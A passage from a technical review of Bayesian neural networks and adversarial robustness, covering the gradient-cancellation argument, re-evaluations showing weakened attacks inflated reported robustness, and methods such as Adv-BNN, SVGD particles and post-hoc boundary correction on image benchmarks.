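Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats a network's weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape, where lower ground means higher posterior probability. It repeatedly gives the ball a random push, follows it for a set number of steps and records its final position. With enough time, the recorded weights follow the true posterior, so researchers call HMC the gold standard. In practice it works only for networks with a few hundred thousand weights, while a ResNet-18 has about 11 million.

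Variational inference instead looks for the best approximation q within a simple family of distributions, by maximising

E over w ~ q of [ log p(labels | pictures, w) ] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term favors weights that explain the training data, and the second keeps q close to the prior. In the mean-field version, each weight has its own independent Gaussian, so training learns a mean and a standard deviation for every weight but no correlations between weights. This approximation often understates the uncertainty.

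Monte Carlo dropout takes even less computation. It leaves dropout on at prediction time and treats each random pattern of switched-off units as one sample from the posterior. Function-space variational inference uses an objective like the one above, but applies it to the distribution over the network's outputs instead of its weights. Feng and colleagues included this method in their tests as the state of the art for uncertainty estimates.

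### Why the gradients might cancel

The theoretical argument comes from Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*. In MNIST, for example, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, some pixels near the corners are always black, with value 0. The weight on such a pixel never affects the training loss, so ordinary training leaves it near its random starting value, and an attacker can change the network's score by brightening the pixel. In a Bayesian neural network, the weight's posterior equals its prior, because the data contain no information about it. The prior is symmetric around zero, so for every sampled network whose score rises when the pixel brightens, there is an equally probable one whose score falls.

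Suppose there are two classes, and two sampled networks each give a picture a score of 1, where a positive score means the prediction is correct. Their weights on the corner pixel are +3 and −3. An attack that brightens the pixel by 0.5 changes the scores to 2.5 and −0.5, so the second network misclassifies the picture. But the networks now assign the right class probabilities of 0.92 and 0.38, which average to 0.65, so the averaged prediction is still correct.

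Carbone and colleagues generalise this under four assumptions: unlimited training data, a network large enough to fit any function, an exact posterior under an uninformative prior, and data that lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. The last assumption is plausible because nearly all random arrays of pixels look like static, not digits.

Given unlimited data and a large enough network, training reaches zero loss everywhere on the surface. Moving along the surface then can't change the loss, so any gradient must point straight off it. The data don't constrain what the network does out there. For any network with gradient v at a picture, Carbone and colleagues show that another network gives the same outputs on the surface but has gradient −v. Both explain the data equally well, so the posterior should weight them equally and their gradients should cancel:

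E over w ~ p(w | data) of [ ∇ₓ L(x, w) ] = 0

An attack that follows this average gradient has no direction to go in.

### How well the premises hold

One gap in the pairing argument is that an opposite network can exist without the posterior giving the two kinds of network equal total probability. The same six researchers describe the earlier result as a conjecture and prove a version of it in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022). Infinitely wide networks with independent Gaussian priors behave like Gaussian processes, whose average prediction has an explicit formula. They use this formula to show that the average gradient of the network's output is exactly zero in every direction off the surface, however little training data there is.

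In exchange, the new proof requires the surface to be a linear subspace, such as a flat plane through the origin. Images in which certain pixels are always black form such a subspace, but images in general do not. For example, sliding a digit across the frame traces a curved path through the space of images. Bortolussi and colleagues reply, reasonably but without proof, that a prediction depends mostly on nearby training examples, so a surface that is nearly flat locally may be enough.

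Real networks also have finite width. In a synthetic problem with data along a line in a plane, Bortolussi and colleagues measured the average gradient off the line. As the number of hidden neurons rose from 16 to 512, it fell from 0.056 to 0.013 for networks trained with HMC and from 0.43 to 0.12 for ordinary networks. The Bayesian gradients were much smaller, as the theory predicts, but not zero. Extra width reduced the gradient by a similar factor in both kinds of network.

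The exact posterior is the hardest premise to satisfy, since HMC requires too much computation for large networks and the theorem gives no guarantee for faster approximations. Carbone and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to tell how close a given network is to the theoretical limit.

Even if every premise held, a vanishing average gradient would not rule out adversarial examples. A gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimally small change, but the attacker can make a change as large as the budget allows. In the corner-pixel example, the cancellation holds at any distance because each score changes linearly. Deep networks are not linear, so their average prediction can be flat at the original picture and still change class further away.

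A zero loss gradient also occurs in any single non-Bayesian network that fits the data perfectly, because a loss that can't go below zero is at its minimum wherever it equals zero. Such networks are still easy to fool. The zero gradient is the limiting case of the saturation that Croce and Hein found in cross-entropy, which attackers avoid by changing the loss. The later theorem is more informative because it concerns the network's output instead of the loss, but Bortolussi and colleagues claim protection only against gradient-based attacks. They also point out that the individual networks in the posterior can remain vulnerable, since only the average of their gradients vanishes.

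A small gradient gives little protection even against PGD, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. A gradient of one billionth produces as large a step as a gradient of one, unless the computer rounds the smaller one to zero.

### The claim that the trade-off disappears

Both papers also report that Bayesian networks can avoid the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Carbone and colleagues trained more than 1,000 networks of different sizes and settings on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which has clothing images in the same format. They attacked each network with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of the full budget, and measured how much the output probabilities changed. More accurate networks changed more under attack if they were ordinary networks, but less if they were trained with HMC. Mean-field variational networks behaved more like ordinary ones.

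The HMC result is weak evidence. FGSM is a weak attack, and the experiment used different budgets for the three training methods. More accurate networks also tend to have lower losses and therefore smaller gradients, so they can look more robust simply because FGSM works less well on them.

A table in Bortolussi and colleagues' paper shows a trade-off between the methods. It covers networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, attacked with PGD at a budget of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.05 for Fashion-MNIST (pixel values run from 0 to 1):

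| Training method | MNIST clean / PGD | Fashion-MNIST clean / PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% / 33.4% | 89.1% / 41.0% |
| Mean-field variational | 97.4% / 50.8% | 86.2% / 58.1% |
| HMC | 91.4% / 86.4% | 82.8% / 63.9% |

Each gain in measured robustness comes with a loss of clean accuracy. The robustness figures are also probably too high, because Bortolussi and colleagues define their attack as the weaker, average-loss kind.

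They also tried ZOO, an attack that needs only the network's outputs, and again found the Bayesian networks harder to fool. But ZOO estimates the gradient from small differences in those outputs, so a loss too flat for PGD may also be too flat for ZOO.

### What happened when the attacks were corrected

In some of Carbone and colleagues' original experiments, gradient attacks did worse than random noise, which is a standard sign of gradient masking. They compared FGSM and PGD with a random attack that moves each pixel up or down at random by the full budget. On 500 MNIST images at a budget of 0.1, the HMC network classified 97.0% correctly under PGD but only 85.0% under random noise. Random noise was also the stronger attack in both Fashion-MNIST tests. Carbone and colleagues took this as confirmation that the gradients had vanished. But random noise stays within the budget too, so the network's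 robust accuracy on those MNIST images could not have been above 85%.

The published code combined the double softmax, the average-loss attack and the numerical overflow described earlier. Feng and colleagues corrected all three, dividing the scores by 100 during the attack and then testing the resulting images on the original, unscaled network. PGD used 40 steps instead of the original 15:

| MNIST network | Clean (re-measured) | FGSM, reported | FGSM, re-measured | PGD, reported | PGD, re-measured |
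|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.9% | 96.0% | 11.6% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Mean-field variational | 97.4% | 93.6% | 51.5% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the original attacks had a budget of 0.1 and Feng and colleagues report a budget of 0.3 for theirs. That is standard for MNIST, but some of the drop must come from the larger budget, and the table doesn't show how much.

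Their other experiments don't have this problem, because they compare Bayesian and ordinary networks under the same attack. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at the usual budget of 8/255:

| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 24.0% | 4.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.1% | 26.5% | 4.2% |
| Mean-field variational | 94.8% | 37.2% | 5.3% |
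| Function-space variational | 93.5% | 43.9% | 5.2% |

The function-space network looks 20 points more robust than the ordinary one under FGSM, but the difference is half a point under PGD. Every network does worse under PGD than random guessing among ten classes. Averaging raised clean accuracy in two cases, by 0.7 points with dropout and 1.3 points with mean-field inference.

HMC did no better in the settings where Feng and colleagues could run it. With a convolutional network of about 100,000 weights, accuracy under PGD on MNIST was 0.6% for HMC and 1.1% for an ordinary network, and on Fashion-MNIST it was 6.7% for HMC and 8.0% for the ordinary network. They also tried a range of smaller budgets and found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks, although the results varied considerably with the training settings.

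Feng and colleagues accept the theorem but dispute the experiments. These positions are compatible because none of the tested networks was close to infinitely wide. A much larger network with an accurate posterior might still be more robust, but running HMC on one currently takes too much compute to test this.

### Penalising sensitivity to the input

Another approach keeps training on clean data but adds a penalty that makes the network less sensitive to small changes. Zhang, Hua and colleagues, in *Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization* (2021), start from a bound on how much one layer can amplify a perturbation ξ:

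E‖f(x + ξ) − f(x)‖ ≤ Lip · E‖W‖₂ · ‖ξ‖

W is the layer's random weight matrix, and its spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Lip is the corresponding limit for the layer's activation function, usually 1. If E‖W‖₂ is 2 and Lip is 1, a perturbation of length 0.1 changes the layer's output by at most 0.2 on average.

Estimating E‖W‖₂ directly is slow, so Zhang and colleagues penalise an upper bound on it. They add the spectral norm of the mean weights to three terms that measure the spread of the random part: its largest row, its largest column and its largest expected single entry. They square this sum for each layer, add up the squares and include the total in the variational loss with weight λ. In their timing test, using the bound instead of the direct estimate reduced training time from 1,655 to 411 seconds per pass through the data.

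The bound is too loose to guarantee much. The layers' factors multiply, so three layers that each double a perturbation can make it eight times as long. The bound also uses Euclidean length, while the attack limits each pixel separately, so small changes to many pixels can add up to a long perturbation. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.16 gives a perturbation of length about 4.5.

In the original tests on MNIST, the penalty raised accuracy from 9.0% to 43.7% under FGSM at a budget of 0.16, but only from 4.2% to 9.5% under PGD. Clean accuracy fell by 0.2 points. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar network gained 10.5 points under PGD at a budget of 0.1 but lost 5.6 points of clean accuracy.

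Feng and colleagues found that this code computed the attack's gradient from a single randomly drawn network and then tested the perturbation on others. It also used a PGD step size of at least 10,000, for pixel values between 0 and 1. With steps that large, each pixel jumps to one end of its allowed range every time, so the attack can't settle anywhere in between. They retrained the network with the published code and compared the original attack with a corrected one:

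| MNIST budget | FGSM, original / corrected | PGD, original / corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 44.2% / 24.0% | 11.4% / 4.2% |
| 0.3 | 25.3% / 8.6% | 3.6% / 0.04% |

The penalised network is clearly not robust. It is less certain whether the penalty helps at all, because Feng and colleagues give no corrected result for the same network without it.

### Using uncertainty to catch attacks

A weaker claim is that Bayesian networks can detect adversarial inputs. Attacked pictures lie away from the training data, so the sampled networks should disagree about them, and a system could then withhold its prediction. The usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. This entropy has two parts, one from ambiguity in the picture and one from disagreement between the networks,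 called epistemic uncertainty. If every sampled network gives "cat" and "dog" 50% each, the uncertainty comes from the picture. If half the networks give "cat" 100% and the other half give "dog" 100%, the average is the same but the uncertainty is epistemic.

Smith and Gal reported in 2018 that epistemic uncertainty helped to detect attacks on a large dropout network that distinguished cats from dogs. Feng and colleagues found three errors in the code. The first was the double softmax again. The second was that the normalisation layers were left in training mode. Because clean, noisy and adversarial pictures were processed in separate batches, the batch statistics could reveal which group a picture belonged to. The third was that the code clipped the noisy comparison pictures to values between 0 and 1 instead of allowing values up to 255. This destroyed most of their content and made them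 all look alike, so the network gave them low uncertainty and the detector seemed to work better than it did. After the errors were corrected, uncertainty detected adversarial pictures no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty did no better than total uncertainty.

Feng and colleagues then tested detection with selective prediction. The network rejects the pictures it is most uncertain about and answers the rest, and the score is its accuracy on the rest, averaged over rejection rates from 0 to 99%. Half the test pictures were clean and half adversarial. If the network is right on all the clean pictures and wrong on all the adversarial ones, they put a perfect detector at 87.5%, random rejection at 50% and the worst possible detector at 12.5%. The combined attack in the table goes after accuracy first and uncertainty second:

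| Inference method | MNIST, PGD / combined | CIFAR-10, PGD / combined |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.2% / 60.2% | too expensive |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 24.6% / 27.3% | 22.9% / 19.7% |
| Mean-field variational | 35.3% / 20.3% | 19.8% / 19.9% |
| Function-space variational | 38.8% / 17.5% | 20.8% / 20.1% |

The three methods that need less compute did much worse than rejecting images at random, because the networks' predictions were more certain on adversarial images than on clean ones. Plain PGD was enough to cause this, even though it is designed only to make predictions wrong. Pushing an image far into the wrong class also makes most of the sampled networks predict that class.

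HMC is a partial exception. Its MNIST score stayed above 50%, so its uncertainty still carried some information about which pictures were adversarial. On Fashion-MNIST its score fell to 41%, below chance but well above the other methods' 24% to 29%. A more accurate posterior therefore seems to improve detection somewhat, but not enough to make it reliable.

Bayesian neural networks are also often used to detect unfamiliar kinds of input, such as a picture of a shoe given to a digit classifier. Feng and colleagues mixed images of digits and clothing, and perturbed only the clothing images to lower the network's uncertainty about them. The selective score fell from about 84% to 47% with HMC and to between 15% and 20% with the other methods, because the network rejected the digits before the clothing.

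Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) generalise such attacks in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*. Their attacker can choose a target for any average computed from the network's predictions, or for the whole predicted distribution, and only needs to be able to sample from the model. For a single average μ(x) and a target G, the attack minimises (μ(x) − G)², whose gradient is 2(μ(x) − G) · ∇μ(x). Both factors depend on unknown averages, and estimating them from the same samples would bias their product, so Arce and colleagues draw a separate set of samples for each.

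They tested this on a variational network with two layers of ten neurons, trained on MNIST digits and also shown pictures of letters. Before the attack, the network was clearly less certain about the letters. An attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 nearly removed this difference. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of that size is equivalent in ℓ2 norm to changing one pixel by half its range. The network is too small to show how well larger ones would resist, but the result agrees with Feng and colleagues' result, which used a different norm and attack. Researchers have also started using Feng and colleagues' combined attack as a routine test, for example in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025).

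Arce and colleagues found it easier to make the network uncertain about digits than certain about letters. An attacker who can't get a wrong answer past the filter may therefore still be able to make the system reject legitimate inputs.

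## Adversarial training of a distribution over weights

Bayesian networks trained only on clean images are about as easy to fool as ordinary networks. An obvious remedy is to learn the distribution over weights from adversarially perturbed images instead. Averaging predictions over this distribution might add to the robustness that adversarial training gives, or recover some of the clean accuracy that it loses.

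### The Adv-BNN objective

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, combined adversarial training with mean-field variational inference. They kept the usual variational objective but replaced each training picture xᵢ with the worst picture x̃ᵢ within the perturbation budget, so training maximises

Σᵢ min over x̃ᵢ of E over w ~ q of [ log p(yᵢ | x̃ᵢ, w) ] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The minimum is outside the expectation, so the attacker must choose one perturbation per picture that works against the whole distribution of networks. The clean picture is within the budget, so the minimum is at most the value for the clean picture. The new objective is therefore a lower bound on the usual one, which is itself a lower bound on the log probability of the training labels.

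The second term penalises distance from the prior. If a weight has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and its prior has mean zero and standard deviation σ₀, the penalty for that weight is

KL = ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/(2σ₀²) − ½

For a weight with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05, and a prior with standard deviation 0.15, the three terms are 1.10, 0.28 and −0.5, so the penalty is about 0.88. Moving the mean to zero would lower it only to 0.65. Most of the penalty comes from the narrow spread, so here it mainly keeps the weight random.

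These penalties add up quickly. A million such weights would have a total penalty of about 876,000. STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes with 96 by 96 pixels each, has only 5,000 labelled training pictures, so that comes to 175 per picture. A network that guesses evenly among ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of just 2.3. To stop the penalty from swamping the data, Liu and colleagues multiply it by a factor α between 0 and 1:

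loss = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x̃ᵢ, w) + (α/N) · KL(q ‖ prior)

α was 1 for CIFAR-10 and 1/50 for the other two datasets. Setting α to 1/50 has the same effect as counting each of the N training images 50 times, so the learned distribution over weights is narrower than Bayes' rule would justify.

### One training iteration

Each iteration starts by attacking a batch of training images with ten steps of PGD. Every step uses a new draw of the weights, w = μ + σz, where z is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The attacked images then stay fixed while the trainer draws another set of weights, computes the loss and updates μ and σ.

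Writing the weight w as μ + σz puts all the randomness into z, which makes the gradients easy to compute. If g is the gradient of the classification loss with respect to w, then the gradient is g for μ and g·z for σ. For example, if μ is 0.1, σ is 0.05 and z is 1.2, then w is 0.16. If raising w would raise the loss, the update lowers both μ and σ. It lowers σ because a smaller σ would have put this draw closer to 0.1. The penalty pulls μ towards zero, and it raises σ whenever σ is below σ₀.

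An Adv-BNN has twice as many parameters as an ordinary network but takes only a little longer to train. To classify an image, it averages the predicted probabilities over 10 to 20 random draws of the weights.

Liu and colleagues expected random weights to help because adversarial training doesn't generalise well. To a first approximation, this training minimises the loss plus ε times the size of the loss gradient with respect to the image, so it makes the network less sensitive to small changes to the image. On CIFAR-10, this sensitivity falls on the training images but stays high on the test images. Random weights also reduce sensitivity, and the researchers hoped the two effects would add up.

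The tests used 20-step PGD. ImageNet-143 is a subset of ImageNet with 64×64-pixel images. The smaller perturbation budget in the table is 0.035 (about 9/255) for CIFAR-10 and STL-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet-143, and the larger budget is twice that.

| Dataset | Method | Clean | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 80.3% | 31.1% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adv-BNN | 79.7% | 45.4% | 18.6% |
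| STL-10 | Adversarial training | 63.2% | 27.4% | 7.0% |
| STL-10 | Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet-143 | Adversarial training | 48.7% | 23.0% | 7.5% |
| ImageNet-143 | Adv-BNN | 47.3% | 39.3% | 24.6% |

Adv-BNN gained 10 to 16 points of robust accuracy at the smaller budget and lost 0.6 to 3.3 points of clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues suggest that a smaller α could recover the lost clean accuracy. They also found that a Bayesian network without adversarial training was no more robust than an ordinary one, which agrees with the corrected tests by Feng and colleagues.

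### Why the attack was too weak

The test attack, like the training attack, drew one set of weights at each step. Liu and colleagues expected the gradient noise to cancel over many steps, and even 1,000 steps hardly lowered the measured accuracy.

PGD follows only the sign of each gradient entry, and noise from sampling the weights often makes that sign wrong. Suppose a single draw of the weights gives the right sign for some colour value 60% of the time. Out of 20 steps, about 12 go the right way and 8 the wrong way, for a net movement of four steps. If the noise is normally distributed, averaging the gradient over ten draws gives the right sign about 79% of the time and a net movement of 11 or 12 steps. Running the noisy attack for longer doesn't solve the problem, because the perturbation budget limits movement in the right direction and wrong steps keep undoing it.

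Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, re-tested the published STL-10 network with gradients averaged over several draws and 150 steps. Problems in the published code prevented a re-test on the other two datasets. Zimmermann also tuned the training of the ordinary network to get a stronger baseline, and trained a new Adv-BNN against the averaged attack:

| STL-10 network | Clean | 0.035, one draw | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, one draw | 0.07, averaged |
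|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, tuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | same | 10.8% | same |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, trained on averaged attack | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% (see below) | 13.4% |

The ordinary network has no random weights, so both attacks are the same for it.

The 31.2% in the last row for one draw at a budget of 0.07 is probably a misprint. It repeats the figure for the averaged attack at 0.035. It would also mean that doubling the budget lowered this network's accuracy by only 7 points, compared with 16.5 and 19.8 points for the other two. The conclusion doesn't depend on this figure, because the averaged attack is the better test.

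Under that attack, Adv-BNN loses its advantage in robustness. Its robust accuracy is level with the tuned ordinary network's at 0.035 and about two points lower at 0.07. Its clean accuracy is still six points higher, but that gain may not come from the Bayesian method. Before Zimmermann tuned it, the ordinary network had 63.2% clean and 27.4% robust accuracy, so the tuning lowered clean accuracy by nine points and raised robust accuracy by three. Adv-BNN's clean accuracy falls between those of the tuned and untuned networks, and its robust accuracy is within two points of what one would expect from an ordinary network with intermediate settings.

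The noisy training attack probably explains much of the rest. Training against a weak attack is similar to training with a smaller budget, which favours clean accuracy. With the averaged attack in training, Adv-BNN's clean accuracy fell to 53.2%, just below the ordinary network's. Its robust accuracy was 0.6 points higher than the ordinary network's at the smaller budget and 2.6 points higher at the larger one. Zimmermann thought the choice of training settings could account for such a small gain.

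Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022) also tested Adv-BNN with averaged gradients in *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk*. Their STL-10 results, 31.4% and 9.1%, are close to Zimmermann's. On CIFAR-10, Adv-BNN's robust accuracy fell from 45.4% to 37.7% at 0.035 and from 18.6% to 8.1% at 0.07.

Adv-BNN's 37.7% is still 6.6 points better than the ordinary network's 31.1%, but that baseline is weak. Dbouk and Shanbhag's adversarially trained ResNet-20, a small network, kept 45.7% accuracy at 8/255, and the slightly larger budget here would explain only about five points of the 14.6-point gap. Better training of the ordinary network could therefore easily remove Adv-BNN's remaining advantage on CIFAR-10, as it did on STL-10.

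### Sampling the attack as well as the weights

Adv-BNN learns a distribution over networks but trains against a single worst perturbation of each picture. Ye and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Learning*, used a distribution over the attacker's data as well, hoping to prepare the network for attacks stronger than the ones in a fixed training budget. Their method alternates between drawing a perturbed dataset D̃, given the current weights, and drawing new weights, given that dataset:

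attacker: p(D̃ | w, D) ∝ exp( L(D̃, w) − β · c(D̃, D) )

learner: p(w | D̃) ∝ exp( −L(D̃, w) ) · p(w)

D is the clean training data, L is the total loss, c is the cost of the perturbation, and β is the coefficient on that cost. The attacker's rule gives higher probability to datasets on which the current network does badly, and the learner's rule gives higher probability to weights that classify the perturbed dataset well.

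Alternating draws of this kind are called Gibbs sampling. If the two rules are conditional distributions of a single joint distribution, then under fairly general conditions the draws eventually follow that joint distribution, and the sampled weights follow a posterior. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) proves that no such joint distribution exists for these two rules.

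The learner's rule requires the joint distribution to have the form exp(−L) · p(w) · h, where h may depend on the two datasets but not on the weights. For fixed weights, the attacker's rule would then have to be proportional to exp(−L) · h. Since it is proportional to exp(L − βc), h would have to be proportional to exp(2L − βc). But L depends on the weights, so h would too, which contradicts the requirement. The contradiction disappears only if the loss is the sum of a term for the data and a term for the weights. A perturbation would then raise the loss of every network by the same amount, which is not true of any useful classifier.

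A NeurIPS reviewer of *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (2018) raised this problem before publication, noting that the paper didn't analyse the joint posterior, so readers couldn't tell what distribution the weights would follow once the algorithm converged. The reviewer also thought the method was very similar to Bayesian GANs, which alternate between sampling a network that generates data and a network that tries to tell generated data from real data. In the blog post *Bayesian GANs*, the statistics blogger Xi'an tried that scheme on a very simple problem with one parameter on each side and flat priors. It failed to converge because the alternating draws had no stable distribution.

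Given the proof, the weights sampled by Ye and Zhu's method don't come from a posterior, so there is no Bayesian justification for reading their disagreement as uncertainty. The method could still train good classifiers, and *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* explicitly leaves that question aside. The draws could settle into a stable distribution, especially since the method penalizes large perturbations and can use a proper prior, and an average over the resulting networks could be accurate.

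The measured gains were modest. One NeurIPS reviewer described the results on Fashion-MNIST and traffic signs as slightly better than those of other methods, and another pointed out that they were slightly worse at small budgets.

The contradiction doesn't affect Adv-BNN, which optimises a single objective and has no attacker's distribution to reconcile with the learner's. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) defines a robust posterior consistently by replacing the usual log-likelihood loss with its worst case under attack, and derives guarantees for linear regression. Another option is to treat the attack as a random channel that corrupts the input, and include uncertainty about the attacker in one probability model.

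### Pushing the sampled networks apart

Adv-BNN's approximate posterior has a single peak, so all the networks it samples are variations on the one with the mean weights. They are likely to share most of its weak spots. The true posterior of a neural network usually has many separate peaks, and Doan and colleagues tried to cover several of them with ten complete networks, which they call particles. The particles train together by Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which updates particle i as follows:

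wᵢ ← wᵢ − η · Σⱼ [ k(wⱼ, wᵢ) · ∇L(wⱼ) − (γ/n) · ∇k(wⱼ, wᵢ) ]

Both gradients are with respect to wⱼ, η is the step size, n is the number of particles and γ sets the strength of the repulsion. The function k measures the similarity of two networks, and is 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as their weights move apart. The first term lowers the loss using the gradients of all the particles, but counts those similar to the particle being updated more heavily. The second term pushes similar particles apart. If two networks have a single weight each, at 0.9 and 1.1, and the loss is lowest at 1.0, the first term pulls both weights towards 1.0 and the second pushes them away from it.

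Doan and colleagues also penalise changes in how much the particles disagree. Their measure of disagreement is epistemic uncertainty, which they call information gain and compute as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Their conjecture is that a robust model should have the same information gain on a clean picture x as on its attacked version x̃, so the full loss is

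L(x̃) + λ · | IG(x) − IG(x̃) |

Suppose all ten networks assign probability 1 to "cat" for a clean picture, so its information gain is 0. If an attack makes five of them assign probability 1 to "dog" instead, the information gain rises to ln 2, or 0.69. With λ = 5, the value for CIFAR-10, the penalty is about 3.5. If the ten networks were identical, their predictions would always match and the penalty would always be 0, so the method needs the repulsion between particles to keep them different.

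The title of the paper promises a provable bound on risk, but the proof doesn't support the information-gain penalty. The appendix first derives a valid bound on the gap between the error rates on clean and attacked pictures:

gap ≤ 1 − E over x of exp( E over w of Σ_c p(c | x, w) · log p(c | x̃, w) )

Here c runs over the classes. The bound is small if the networks give confident, matching predictions for both versions of the picture, and it doesn't involve information gain. The main theorem subtracts λ times the difference in information gain inside the exponential, which can only make the bound looser. The appendix then claims a tighter version, but derives it by replacing the exponent with something at least as large. This can shrink the right-hand side, so it may no longer be an upper bound.

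Even the valid version of the bound is very loose. Suppose a network gives the right class a probability of 90% and splits the rest evenly among nine other classes, both before and after the attack. The gap is zero, but the bound is 42 percentage points.

The case for the penalty therefore rests on the experiments. These are the results under PGD with averaged gradients, as clean accuracy followed by accuracy at budgets of 0.035 and 0.07:

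| Method | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, one network | 80.3 / 31.1 / 10.3% | 63.2 / 27.4 / 7.0% |
| Adv-BNN | 79.7 / 37.7 / 8.1% | 59.9 / 31.4 / 9.1% |
| Ten particles, SVGD only | not given | 63.6 / 36.6 / 19.4% |
| Ten particles, SVGD and information gain | 83.6 / 50.2 / 16.9% | 64.3 / 48.2 / 27.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the full method's clean accuracy was 3.3 points higher than adversarial training's, and its robust accuracy was 19 points higher at a perturbation budget of 0.035. On STL-10 at the same budget, replacing Adv-BNN's single-peaked posterior with ten particles raised robust accuracy by about 5 points, and adding the information-gain penalty raised it by another 12.

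The comparison favours the particles because the baseline is a single network with a tenth of the parameters. A fairer baseline would be an average of ten networks, each given ordinary adversarial training, since averaging robust networks can itself raise both clean and robust accuracy.

A more serious doubt is that Doan and colleagues averaged the gradients of the particles' separate losses, which is the weaker average-loss attack. This may matter little for Adv-BNN, because its sampled networks are so similar, but the ten particles are very different from each other. When Doan and colleagues attacked individual particles at a budget of 0.015, less than half the training budget, the attacked particle's accuracy fell to 0%, while the others still classified most of those pictures correctly. At that budget, a single network with ordinary adversarial training kept 58.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10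 and 46.7% on STL-10.

So the particles aren't individually robust, and the robustness of the average comes from their disagreement. Attacks on the particles' average loss are least reliable when the particles differ this much, and an attack on the loss of the averaged prediction might find many more adversarial examples.

Doan and colleagues also found that increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps made little difference, and that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was much weaker than PGD, leaving 78.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 0.035. These results are evidence against severe gradient masking, but neither shows that PGD was maximising the right loss. Until the method has held up against an attack that maximises the loss of the averaged prediction, its 50.2% robust accuracy is best treated as a loose upper estimate.

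### Spreading the sensitivity across pixels

Attacking the network at every training step takes a lot of computation. Bender, Li and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid this in *Defense Through Diverse Directions* by making a Bayesian neural network depend evenly on all parts of the image. They reasoned that a network is easier to fool when an attacker has to change only a few pixels.

For each training image, the method draws ten sets of weights, computes the gradient of the output with respect to the image for each set, and rescales each gradient to length 1. One penalty pushes the average of these ten gradients towards zero, so that the sampled networks are sensitive to changes in different directions. Another discourages gradients concentrated on a few pixels. To save computation, only about the last quarter of the network has random weights.

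The reasoning doesn't fit the ℓ∞ attacks that they mostly tested. An attacker who can change every colour value by ε raises the loss, to a first approximation, by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. For a gradient of fixed length, this sum is largest when the entries are all equal in size, so spreading the sensitivity evenly makes an ℓ∞ attack more effective unless the gradient also becomes shorter. The penalty on the average gradient also trains the network to produce the cancellation that Carbone and colleagues described, which can cause gradient masking.

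The measurements suggest this happened. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.03, the two penalties raised accuracy under PGD from 5.6% to 47.7% and lowered clean accuracy only from 89.1% to 88.4%. With a third penalty, which evens out the variance across pixels, accuracy was 60.2% under PGD, 56.6% under single-step FGSM and 55.1% on adversarial examples made against other networks. PGD was therefore the weakest of these attacks, although it should be the strongest.

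Bender and colleagues got their best results by also training on a fixed set of adversarial examples made in advance against another network. This version had 86.3% accuracy on clean images, 73.2% under PGD at a budget of 0.015, and 73.0% at 0.07. Increasing the budget almost fivefold should have lowered accuracy sharply, as it did for every other network in this section. The attack was almost certainly failing, so the 73% is weak evidence of robustness.

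### Correcting a network after training

Bayesian boundary correction leaves a trained network unchanged and adds a small two-layer network that adjusts its output scores. The method learns an approximate posterior over the small network's weights from clean images and sampled adversarial ones. It then samples five versions of the small network from this posterior and averages the five corrected predictions. This takes much less computation than retraining the whole network.

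For a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the method's developers reported 94.7% clean accuracy and 93.7% accuracy under 50-step PGD at 8/255. The uncorrected network had 96.2% clean accuracy and no robustness. If the PGD result were right, the correction would have nearly eliminated the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, and its robust accuracy would be 18 points above the 75.3% of the best model in Bunzel's comparison.

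The developers found, however, that the original version could hardly withstand AutoAttack, so they added random noise to the input. With a small amount of noise, clean accuracy was 91.5% and robust accuracy was 6.3%. More noise lowered clean accuracy to 85.2% and raised robust accuracy to 13.3%.

They also applied the correction to a network trained to model the pictures as well as classify them. This network kept 85.4% accuracy against AutoAttack's version of PGD with cross-entropy loss, but only 22.7% against the version with a loss unaffected by rescaling, and 15.5% against the full suite. Such a large drop from changing the loss suggests that most of the apparent robustness came from saturated gradients. The developers had also found that the average loss gradient shrank towards zero as they added more small networks. They thought this explained why the method was robust, but it could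 equally explain why PGD failed to find the adversarial examples that AutoAttack found.

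## Treating the attack as uncertain

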